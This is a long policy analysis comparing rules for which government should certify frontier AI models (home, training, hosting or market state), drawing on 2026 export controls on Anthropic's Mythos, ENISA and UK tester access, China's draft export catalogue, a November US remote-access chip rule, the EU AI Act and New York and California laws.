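On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would admit ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, to Project Glasswing, the company's programme for trusted testers. This would make ENISA one of the first foreign bodies with access to Mythos. European Commission officials had travelled to San Francisco in late May to negotiate.

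Press accounts differ on what ENISA lost on 12 June. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington* lists it among the organisations that the order cut off. But Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* describes an offer, with the terms of secure access still under discussion, and a later Next Web article, *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*, says the same. ENISA probably lost a promise of access rather than access it already had.

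Either way, Anthropic could no longer keep its offer, and the Europeans had to take their case to Washington. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that such emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The British institute had helped test Fable's safeguards a few weeks earlier.

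On 26 June, Lutnick eased the order with a letter that lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees (quoted in Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). Every organisation on the list was American, according to Chatham House. In the same letter, Lutnick recorded a commitment by Anthropic, possibly in return, to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). That same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*).

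Commerce withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations for longer. For much of the summer, the agency that defends the networks of France and 26 other countries could not use Mythos, although a French engineer at an approved American company could.

Regnier confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing the model (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). The agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. It could use Mythos only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The American order accounts for only part of that delay, since Anthropic and the Commission were also negotiating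 the terms. The Commission is now building its own secure platform for testing such models, which it wants ready by the end of 2026. The platform would address worries about leaks, but the Commission would still need access to models to test on it.

### American testers first

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

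A senior American official gave two reasons. The first was that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The second was the companies' nationality: "Because they're American companies". The official described this as the policy for every new frontier model.

Every country could give a security reason for going first, but only the developer's home state can insist on it. A model that can find thousands of unknown software flaws is dangerous to anyone who hasn't yet repaired them, so a government would reasonably want its own repairs done before more people can use the model. Britain, for example, also has hospitals and banks with flaws to repair.

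Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute. It said when announcing the model that only a set of American organisations had access and that it was working with the government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time within a month that the company had not submitted a model to the institute.

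No one appears to have cited a law this time. The companies still had a strong incentive to comply, because the June order had shown what the government could do to a model it objected to. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the American testing framework voluntary "in name only". If that is right, foreign testers might still have to wait for Washington's approval even if courts decided that a prompt is not an export.

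The British institute couldn't demand the models, so Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, privately lobbied Washington. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that the institute could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from the first newspaper report to the second, but the institute's wait for Mythos 5.1 had begun earlier.

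Google DeepMind, a laboratory in London, is on that list. If the Telegraph's account is accurate, British officials needed the American government to change its policy before they could test the laboratory's models. The American government had evidently considered the parent company rather than where the researchers work.

The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment on the reversal, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The article said developers could share models before release, but that could still mean after the Americans had finished. Two days later, Conner still listed as an open question whether the unpublished American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

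Britain wants access partly for its own defence and partly for independence. Narayan argued that the laboratories could not be left to regulate themselves, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham had promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue common safety standards. President Trump has said that American developers should largely police themselves. When a country disagrees with the home state about how much testing is enough, it most needs its own test results but may also have the most trouble getting them.

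### China's draft list

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Companies would need permission to export restricted technologies and could not export prohibited ones. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited technologies would include the core technology of large models trained on important and sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information systems.

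The ministries cited national security, and a Fortune headline quotes a concern about "misuse and abuse" of the technology (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that they also presented the revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country. The draft was not yet final, but a duty to register some transfers in advance took effect on the day of publication, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

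China's draft takes a position on the question that American law leaves open. It covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). In Rozenshtein's terms, China would control the weights but not access.

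Foreign testers could therefore keep sending requests to a Chinese model from abroad. They could also test the many Chinese models whose weights are already public, since the draft exempts technology that developers have released as open source. But if a British institute wanted to hold the weights of a closed model, perhaps to check how easily someone could remove the safeguards, it would be asking for a technology transfer. The developer would need Beijing's permission to transfer a restricted technology and could not transfer a prohibited one.

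A Chinese developer might avoid the problem by letting the institute query a version without safeguards through a private API. Judging by the published summaries, the draft would allow this, but a Chinese company might not dare to offer a foreign government such a version without asking its own government first. On paper, the Chinese draft would obstruct foreign testing less than the American order of 12 June, which covered every kind of access.

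### What a foreign certifier would depend on

None of these measures was a certification, since the US government never published a finding that Fable met or failed a standard. They still support the main argument for the headquarters rule, which is the home state's power over the developer. With one letter, the US government removed two models worldwide in an evening, an option no other government had.

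The events around Fable are much weaker evidence that a home state would judge models well. American officials helped test Fable before its release, and the government then banned it because of a report from a company. A working certifier might have reached the same decision, but it would have had to explain what had changed since the testing.

Suppose instead that E had to certify M for its own market. E's testers would need a version without safeguards. If A forbade the developer to provide one, E could refuse the certificate and keep M off its market, which would protect E's residents from M but also deprive them of it. A could not force E to approve M, but it could prevent E from testing M and so would in effect have a veto over M's sale in E. Making B or C, where much of the training takes place, responsible for certification would weaken this veto only if they could examine the weights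 on their own soil without the developer's help.

Britain's experience may exaggerate the problem, because its institute could not threaten to block sales. A developer shut out of a large market would probably lobby its own government to allow the tests. ENISA isn't a good test of this either, since it wanted Mythos for defence and had no power to keep it off the European market. If a regulator with legal rights, such as those the AI Office has under the EU AI Act, demanded a model that an American order forbade the company to share, the company would have to break one of the laws or leave one of the markets, but no such case has arisen yet.

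Both American restrictions were also short. The June order lasted 18 days, and Washington reversed the September request within a few weeks of the first report. Allies could tolerate waiting that long for a certificate. A rival might wait for years, but the 2026 record offers little evidence about that case because it consists mostly of one government's dealings with its allies.

Whichever state certifies, a treaty would need a clause that forbids the home state from blocking another party's tests. The treaty could address the American concern about security by letting the home state delay the tests for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, while it repairs its own systems and warns the other parties of the flaws the model has found.

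## Certification by the state where the model is trained or hosted

Model M's weights pass through data centers in B, C and D, and those governments can inspect the buildings without asking A. A computing-location rule would base the duty to certify on this physical access. States would have to decide whether the duty falls on the state where the model is trained or the one where it is hosted, because a government can find out and prevent different things during training than during hosting.

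### What a host could see and stop

Training M takes 10²⁷ operations (single additions or multiplications). The developer performs 5 × 10²⁶ in A, 3 × 10²⁶ in B and 2 × 10²⁶ in C. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, so a data center with 100,000 of them would need about 58 days for C's share. Including cooling, the data center would draw around 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 average American homes use, so the local power company would know about it long before it opened.

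Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. If M's weights take up one terabyte, two ordinary servers with eight H100s each have enough memory to run a copy. That copy could serve only a few people at a time, but that might be enough for a group building a weapon.

| What a host could check | Training in C | Hosting in D |
|---|---|---|
| Power use | High and steady for weeks | Varies with demand; tiny for a single copy |
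| Chips | Tens of thousands together, with import records | As few as 16 per copy |
| Customer identity | One large tenant | The developer or reseller, but rarely the users |
| Stored weights | Unfinished copies that keep changing | A finished file to compare with the certified one |
| Running copies | Few or none before release | Any in D, but none in B |

The weights matter most to a certifier. C could get around A's power to block tests by ordering the data center's operator to hand over a copy. But the developer may have encrypted the file, and running it without the developer's software would be difficult, so C would probably still need the company's help. B could have an advantage if M is trained to refuse dangerous requests only in the last stage, because the copy that leaves B would lack that training, and testers measuring uplift want such a version. But that copy would also lack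 whatever M learns in C, so a reassuring result in B wouldn't show that the finished model was safe.

C can stop the training done there by ordering the operator to end the job. But the developer saves copies regularly, so it would lose little work and could carry on in another country. Similarly, D can shut down every copy in D, but the copies in B would keep answering customers in E.

### Why data centers appeal to regulators

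Many researchers want governments to regulate AI through the computing power it needs, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews their proposals. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies could secure computing facilities, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules. Egan and Heim want the US government to make these companies check the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks check theirs to prevent money laundering.

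These ideas suit training better than hosting. A training run usually has one identifiable customer who commits to a long job, whereas a hosting site handles many small requests, often from other software. Ansari points out that monitoring those requests also raises more serious privacy problems. In M's case, D's officials could end up reading messages from people in E.

This approach is also attractive because large data centers are few and easy to spot. The research group Epoch AI finds them using satellite images and permits, and by September 2026 it had covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power at only 86 sites (*AI data centers*). A government that can also read electricity meters and customs declarations should be able to find nearly every large site in its territory.

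Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) offer some evidence against this in *No Red Flags*. They say that factories ship far more AI chips than known data centers account for, and estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. Part of their case rests on trade statistics, in which China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending there. Some of that gap arises because China lists the country of manufacture while Taiwan lists the first destination, and the figures also include ordinary servers. But even if the estimate is right, the chips are hidden from the US government, and the Chinese government could presumably find them if it wanted to. Other states face a harder problem, because they might be unable to tell whether a host state had looked.

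### Which host would certify Model M

A training-location rule needs a way to choose among states A, B and C. If each state's share of the training takes place at a single site, four versions of the rule give four different answers.

| Version of the rule | Who certifies M | A change that would alter the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Any state with a site that does at least 10²⁶ operations | A, B and C | Spread the work evenly over 11 sites, and nobody certifies |
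| Any state with a site that does at least 10²⁷ operations | Nobody | Do all the training at one site in A, and A certifies |
| The state with the largest share | A | Move 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations from A to B, and B certifies |
| The state where the final stage takes place | C | Move the last 10²⁵ operations to a new state, and that state certifies |

Both site thresholds fail. The lower one gives M three certifiers, and a developer could avoid it by using 11 sites in turn, each doing about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. The higher one misses M, even though M is ten times as large as a model needs to be to trigger the lower one.

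The EU AI Act avoids this problem by adding up all the computation used to train a model. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if the total exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and M's total is a hundred times that. States can use a total to decide whether a model needs a certificate, but they would still need a second rule to decide which state issues it.

The largest-share rule always identifies a certifier unless states tie, but the developer can change which state that is by moving 11 percent of the work. The rule could also select a state that never has the finished model on its territory. The final-stage rule selects the state where the finished weights are, which is what a certifier would want, but moving just 1 percent of the training would change which state that is. A treaty could make such a move harder by counting a final stage only if it included at least a tenth of the operations.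 The treaty could also require the developer to declare its plan before training, so that the certifier could watch from the start.

### Where the computers are

In May 2025, about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters was in the United States, 15 percent was in China, and the remaining tenth was spread across all other countries, according to Epoch AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. Some of those machines are abroad, where local inspectors have authority over them.

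Most American models would probably have the same certifier under a training-location rule as under a headquarters rule. The two rules differ more for Chinese developers, who have reasons to train abroad. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The United States also bans sales of its most advanced chips to China.

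Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, a practice that was legal when *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it in August. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high as the latest American models. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining banned chips illegally and of using others remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. If the second accusation is true and Moonshot trained Kimi K3 there, Thailand might have had to certify one of the strongest models in the world.

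More states could end up in that position. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive places to build data centers. Its model suggests that getting a site running quickly matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime.

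### The American rule of November 2026

American export law had allowed this kind of renting because BIS, the export control bureau, had treated cloud computing as outside its rules since 2009 (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026)). On 19 November 2026, a new rule narrowed this gap by attaching a condition to the chips.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The data center can be anywhere in the world, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The condition still applies after the chips are sold, so an operator that starts with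 local customers and later switches to Chinese ones can come under it. Data centers that already served such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how fast chips can compute. An H100 chip rates about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed for M, that many chips would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers data centers that are much too small to train M but large enough to host dozens of copies of it.

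A second part of the rule depends on location. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, described in the rule as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the government receives monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

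The rule thus depends on both the data center's location and the nationality of the companies involved. A Malaysian company that wants chips for a data center in Malaysia needs its supplier to get a licence, even if all its customers are local. An American company could usually open an identical data center there without a licence. If either company rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer, the first part of the rule would apply, as it would in Germany. A Chinese company can still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues.

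The chip rules already took a company's nationality into account. In guidance from May, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for chips meant for companies with a Chinese parent. The November rule extends the same test to companies that only rent the chips.

Suppose A is China, B is Malaysia and C is Thailand. The United States would then have no part in developing, hosting or selling M, yet it could obstruct the training in B and C because the chips there are subject to American export law. None of the three certification rules gives a role to the state that controls the chips. That state might be able to stop a training run, but it would have no access to the model, and the November rule doesn't require anyone to test a model.

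The rule also covers computing split across sites by adding together "linked data centers", meaning sites connected so that they share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole. M's sites in A, B and C might not fit this definition, because they work one after another, so they may never operate as a single system, and someone could carry the weights between them on a drive.

### Copied weights and later training

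C's certificate would give little assurance about what happens to M after it leaves C. A one-terabyte file takes less than 15 minutes to copy over a commercial connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the developer sends the weights to a host in another country with weaker filters, C can withdraw the certificate but can't enter the data center. A hosting rule would work better here, since the new host state would have to issue its own certificate before the service began. But cloud companies move work between countries when one site is busy, so the developer would need a certificate from every state that might be used as a backup.

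American rules have given little protection against copying. A January 2026 rule on selling Nvidia chips to China required exporters to verify limits on transfers of model weights, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. But the November rule removed the separate export category for weights. The Biden administration had created that category in January 2025 as part of a framework that nobody enforced.

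Further training is harder to detect because it can be small. Ansari cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on how developers can stay below a threshold, for example by adapting an existing model or by letting a model spend more computation on each answer. With the second method, a capability that once took 10²⁶ training operations might take only 10²⁴. Adapting a model can also remove refusals from its weights, although filters outside the weights can survive. The developer of M could train it in a new state G for another 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the original training, and produce a model that C never examined. A certificate that named the exact weights would not cover the new model, but only the developer and perhaps the operator in G would know that the weights had changed.

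### Hosts without testers

A country that suits data centers may have nobody who can judge whether a model helps people make a pathogen. Of the five countries that the American rule singles out, only Singapore was a founding member of the international network of testing institutes, and the United Arab Emirates wasn't one either. Governments without such experts could hire them or pay private laboratories, but they would be building an institute to examine models whose developers might leave the following year.

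States where a model is trained or hosted would also be under more pressure than a home state to be lenient, because a developer can rent computers in another country much more easily than it can move its headquarters. The Carnegie Endowment's estimate is for delays in opening a data center, not in releasing a model, but it shows how much a few months' delay can cost. A large host such as the United States could resist the pressure to be lenient, but C, with a fifth of one model's training, probably couldn't.

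### Enforcing another state's certificate

Hosts could still be useful without certifying anything. Suppose A, or a group of states with good testers, certifies M and publishes a fingerprint of its weights, a short number computed from the file that would almost certainly change if even one weight changed. B and D could then require data centers to check the fingerprint of any large model before running it, and to refuse models without a certificate.

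While a model is being trained, there is no finished file to check. C would instead ask whether the certifier had approved the run, confirm who the customer was and report how many operations took place. The certifier could add up the operations reported by A, B and C and get 10²⁷, however the developer had divided the work. C would need staff who understand data centers and electricity meters, but it would not need biologists.

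Some of this already happens with chips. The November rule requires data centers and exporters to investigate their customers, including indirect owners (Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026)). In 2024, the United States began a scheme to approve individual data centers abroad as trusted recipients of advanced chips (BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024)). A certifier could similarly approve data centers on condition that they check fingerprints.

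Governments have also carried out checks together. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplied Chinese customers with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia, and American officials suspected it of diverting chips to China. In June 2025, Commerce Department agents and Singapore police inspected the company on site, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Americans had no right to inspect it alone. Singapore also investigated whether someone had made false declarations about servers that went on to Malaysia.

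The arrangement depends on the host's cooperation. Ansari assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models while they run, and finds that 15 could use technology already in commercial use. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. An operator protected by its government could report the fingerprint of the certified M and run something else.

Other states would then have to put pressure on the host, for example by restricting its access to chips. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, and the possible penalties include import restrictions and new licence requirements. Nvidia has reportedly already told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, and banks have put loans for related projects on hold, Nanos and colleagues write. A host that needs Nvidia's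 chips would think carefully before ignoring a certificate that Washington supported. But Horinger runs on Huawei's chips, and a host that could buy enough of those would have less to lose by ignoring it.

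## Certification by each state where the model is sold or used

State E can decide what companies may sell to its residents, even though Model M is trained and hosted elsewhere. A market rule bases certification on that power. Several governments already impose duties that apply when an AI model is offered locally, although most of these laws leave the assessment to the developer.

### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign developers

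The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition of such a model, which must show "significant generality" and be able to competently perform many different tasks. Every model behind a leading chatbot fits this definition.

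A developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU. "Making available" means supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. The location of the chips doesn't matter. If M's developer let one company in Lyon send requests to the data center in B, it would be placing M on the EU market. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models that companies never release.

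Unlike its rules for models, the Act's rules for AI systems (products built on a model) also cover a foreign company that sells nothing in the EU if people there use its system's output. A recruitment firm in A that used M to rank applicants for a French employer could therefore have duties under the Act.

In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets these rules. As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Under the guidelines, offering a model through an API, a download, a chatbot or a copy on a customer's own servers counts as placing it on the market.

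They also cover resale. Suppose M's developer sells only to a software company in D, which builds M into a tutoring app and sells the app in Italy. The developer has normally placed M on the EU market. If the developer has clearly ruled out any use of M in the EU, the software company counts as M's provider instead. A developer can thus avoid the provider's role in the EU by contract, which may leave a small firm responsible for a model it didn't train.

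A foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU before it places a model on the market there, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. The representative checks that the developer has written the required technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office. If the developer appears to be breaking the Act, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why. The EU therefore has someone within reach to question, but the representative need not hold the weights, and officials couldn't test M by visiting the representative's office.

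Training M took far more than the 10²⁵ operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so its developer would have to evaluate M, reduce the risks it found, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate such models itself, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

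Even so, a developer can start selling without anyone's approval and may do its own evaluation of the model. But companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must use outside evaluators. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes two exceptions. Signatories can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already considered safe, or if they cannot find suitable experts.

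### Laws in South Korea, China, New York and California

Four other laws show how differently a government can define its link to a model.

| Law | Link to the territory | Threshold | Local representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | Conduct anywhere that affects the Korean market or users | 10²⁶ training operations for the safety duties, plus criteria set by decree | Yes, for large foreign companies with no office in Korea |
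| China's generative AI measures (since August 2023) | Services offered to the public in mainland China | No computing threshold; services that can influence public opinion must register | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | No, but large developers file a statement with the state |
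| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | None stated | Same as New York's | No |

M exceeds every computing threshold in the table, but many models that the EU regulates do not. According to CSIS, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that three models were above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Developers rarely publish how much computing their models used, so the true counts may be higher.

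None of the four laws requires an independent body to certify that a model won't help people make weapons. South Korea's act supports voluntary certification, and its safety duties require developers to assess risks and report the results to the science ministry. A foreign company needs a Korean representative if its revenue exceeds 1 trillion won, if it earns more than 10 billion won from AI services, or if it has a million daily users in Korea. The largest fine under the act is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer.

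China comes closest to requiring approval. Before launch, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, whose review in practice works much like a licence. The tests mostly concern political content, discrimination and other harmful text rather than uplift. The rules don't apply to a company that uses a model internally without offering it to the public. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked.

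The two American laws require disclosure. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) contains much of the same text, taken from the California law.

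New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, covers only models that are developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in the state (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years and pay fees that fund the supervising office (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

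Both states define catastrophic risk in terms close to a ban on weapons assistance. The definition includes "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It excludes information already public in a similar form. It covers cyberattacks only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directed M step by step in a cyberattack on F's hospitals, the attack might therefore fall outside the definition, although a ban on helping with serious cyberattacks would cover it.

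Lawmakers in both states considered requiring outside evaluators but dropped the idea, so developers need only disclose how much they used them. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, which CSIS describes as recently approved. An Illinois evaluator would be closer to a certifier, but the state still wouldn't decide whether M was safe enough to sell.

### Why the market state has a claim to decide

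E's residents use M, and some of them may be harmed by how other residents use it. They can vote out a government that approves a dangerous model, but they have no vote in A or C. The market rule would also let E set its own balance between safety and access. A country with weak hospital computer systems might reasonably refuse a model that a country with better-protected systems could accept.

The developer could move its headquarters out of A, or its final stage of training out of C, but it would still need E's certificate to sell in E. It could avoid E's requirements only by giving up E's customers, so the Manus case and the small shares of training that decide the outcome under some computing-location rules would no longer matter.

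How much E can demand depends on how much the developer would earn from customers there. If M would earn $800 million a year in E and certification would cost $30 million in staff time and delayed sales, the developer would pay. If M would earn only $10 million, the developer would do better to leave. The EU has more leverage than any single member state because a company that defies the Commission risks losing customers in 27 countries.

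The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) suggests that Europe could use trade leverage and the "gravitational pull" of its market to influence how developers release open models. Existing laws provide little evidence that this works. CSIS finds that the EU, American states and companies have adopted similar safety rules, but doubts that EU influence explains the similarity. The same companies and experts advised most of the lawmakers, and the American bills that passed were those that matched what companies were already doing. A government would need much more leverage to get developers to hand over a version without safeguards, or to accept a ban on sales until its own testers finished.

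### Many assessments of one model

M needs certificates from A, D and E. If the developer sold it in 100 countries, M would need 100 certificates, and another 100 after each substantial update. Few of those countries have competent testers, and every state that tested M would add to the risk that M is stolen.

Even disclosure laws produce some duplication. If an accident involving M killed 60 people and met the definitions in both American states, the developer would have 72 hours to report it to New York and 15 days to report it to California. The EU's Code of Practice generally allows ten days for a death but only two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Filing three reports doesn't cost much, but running three studies of whether biology students can make a pathogen with M's help would cost far more, especially if each state insisted on its own threshold and students.

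New York has a limited remedy for incident reports. Its office may accept a report made under a federal rule if that rule is at least as strict as the state's. Federal officials and New York could rely on the same facts about an incident, but states might find it harder to agree on when a model gives too much help with a weapon.

### Late releases and empty markets

A developer may also respond to a certification requirement by selling elsewhere first. The best evidence is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which examines 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in Britain, relative to the United States.

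Regulation appears to have been the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Data protection law caused most of the trouble, particularly its rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or video faced more obstacles than text models. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but its rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and enforcement began after the study ended.

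The most capable models usually reached Britain and the EU without delay. Britain never had to wait for the model ranked highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The EU waited 71 days for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it led the ranking, although European developers could use the model through the API immediately. No company delayed or withheld a public release in either market in the first five months of 2026.

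These results are fairly reassuring for the EU and Britain, but we can learn little from them about certification in E. No law in the study barred every frontier model from sale until a public authority had tested whether it could help with weapons. Both markets are also large and rich. A country of 3 million people with the same requirement might wait much longer or never receive an application.

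If several small states each required their own certificate, the strictest might protect its residents from M mainly because the developer would decide not to sell there. Its banks and hospitals would then lack a tool that could help them find and repair flaws in their own software. The states could avoid this by assessing models jointly.

### Attacks from a neighbouring state

E also has no leverage over a developer that doesn't want customers there. The developer of a rival model might sell only in D, appoint no representative in E and own nothing there. E can order internet providers to block the service and banks to refuse payments, but a resident with a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country, could probably still subscribe. If the developer sincerely tries to keep E's residents out, E would struggle to argue that the company does business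 there.

M's case is more troubling because everyone may obey the law until the attack. Suppose testers in D and E both find that M gives useful help in 4 out of 100 attempts to make it write software for attacking hospital computers. E refuses the certificate because it allows at most 2, while D allows 5 and grants it. The developer withdraws M from E, as it should.

A criminal in D then buys a subscription. The criminal uses M, running on chips in D, to help write the malicious software and sends it over the internet to a hospital in E. M's developer has made no sale in E, and no one in E has used M. E can prosecute the criminal if D extradites them, but E's refusal to certify M did nothing to prevent the attack.

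If 3 percent of the people who would misuse M in this way live in E, E's refusal stops at most 3 percent of them. It also stops the hospital's engineers from using M to look for weaknesses first. E could end up less safe than if it had approved M, even though its testers judged the danger correctly.

The refusal would help more against some weapons than others. A poisonous gas affects people near the place where it is released, so an attacker in D would have to carry the gas or its ingredients into E, and border controls might stop that. A contagious disease can cross the border with people who don't know they are infected, and malicious software can spread without anyone crossing it. E's safety from epidemics and cyberattacks therefore depends largely on the most permissive state where M is sold.

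E could influence what happens in D by certifying M only if the developer kept the same safeguards for customers everywhere. If the developer fixed the problem by retraining M, it would probably sell the improved weights in every country, because maintaining two versions costs money. If it fixed the problem with a filter, it could easily apply the filter to requests from E and leave it off in D. The worldwide condition would prevent this if E's customers were worth enough for the developer to accept it. D might object that E was regulating sales in D, while E could answer that it was only setting terms for sales at home.

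### Britain's argument over mandatory testing

In September 2026, a British government spokesperson said that existing rules might not always be enough as AI improved (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons business committee, had written to the government about its plans. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, replied on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

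The next month, the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. An AI developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. The power would depend on use in Britain rather than on the developer's location. Smith objects that Parliament would have little time to examine the clause, and that Britain depends on quick access to American and Chinese models because it has no general-purpose frontier developer.

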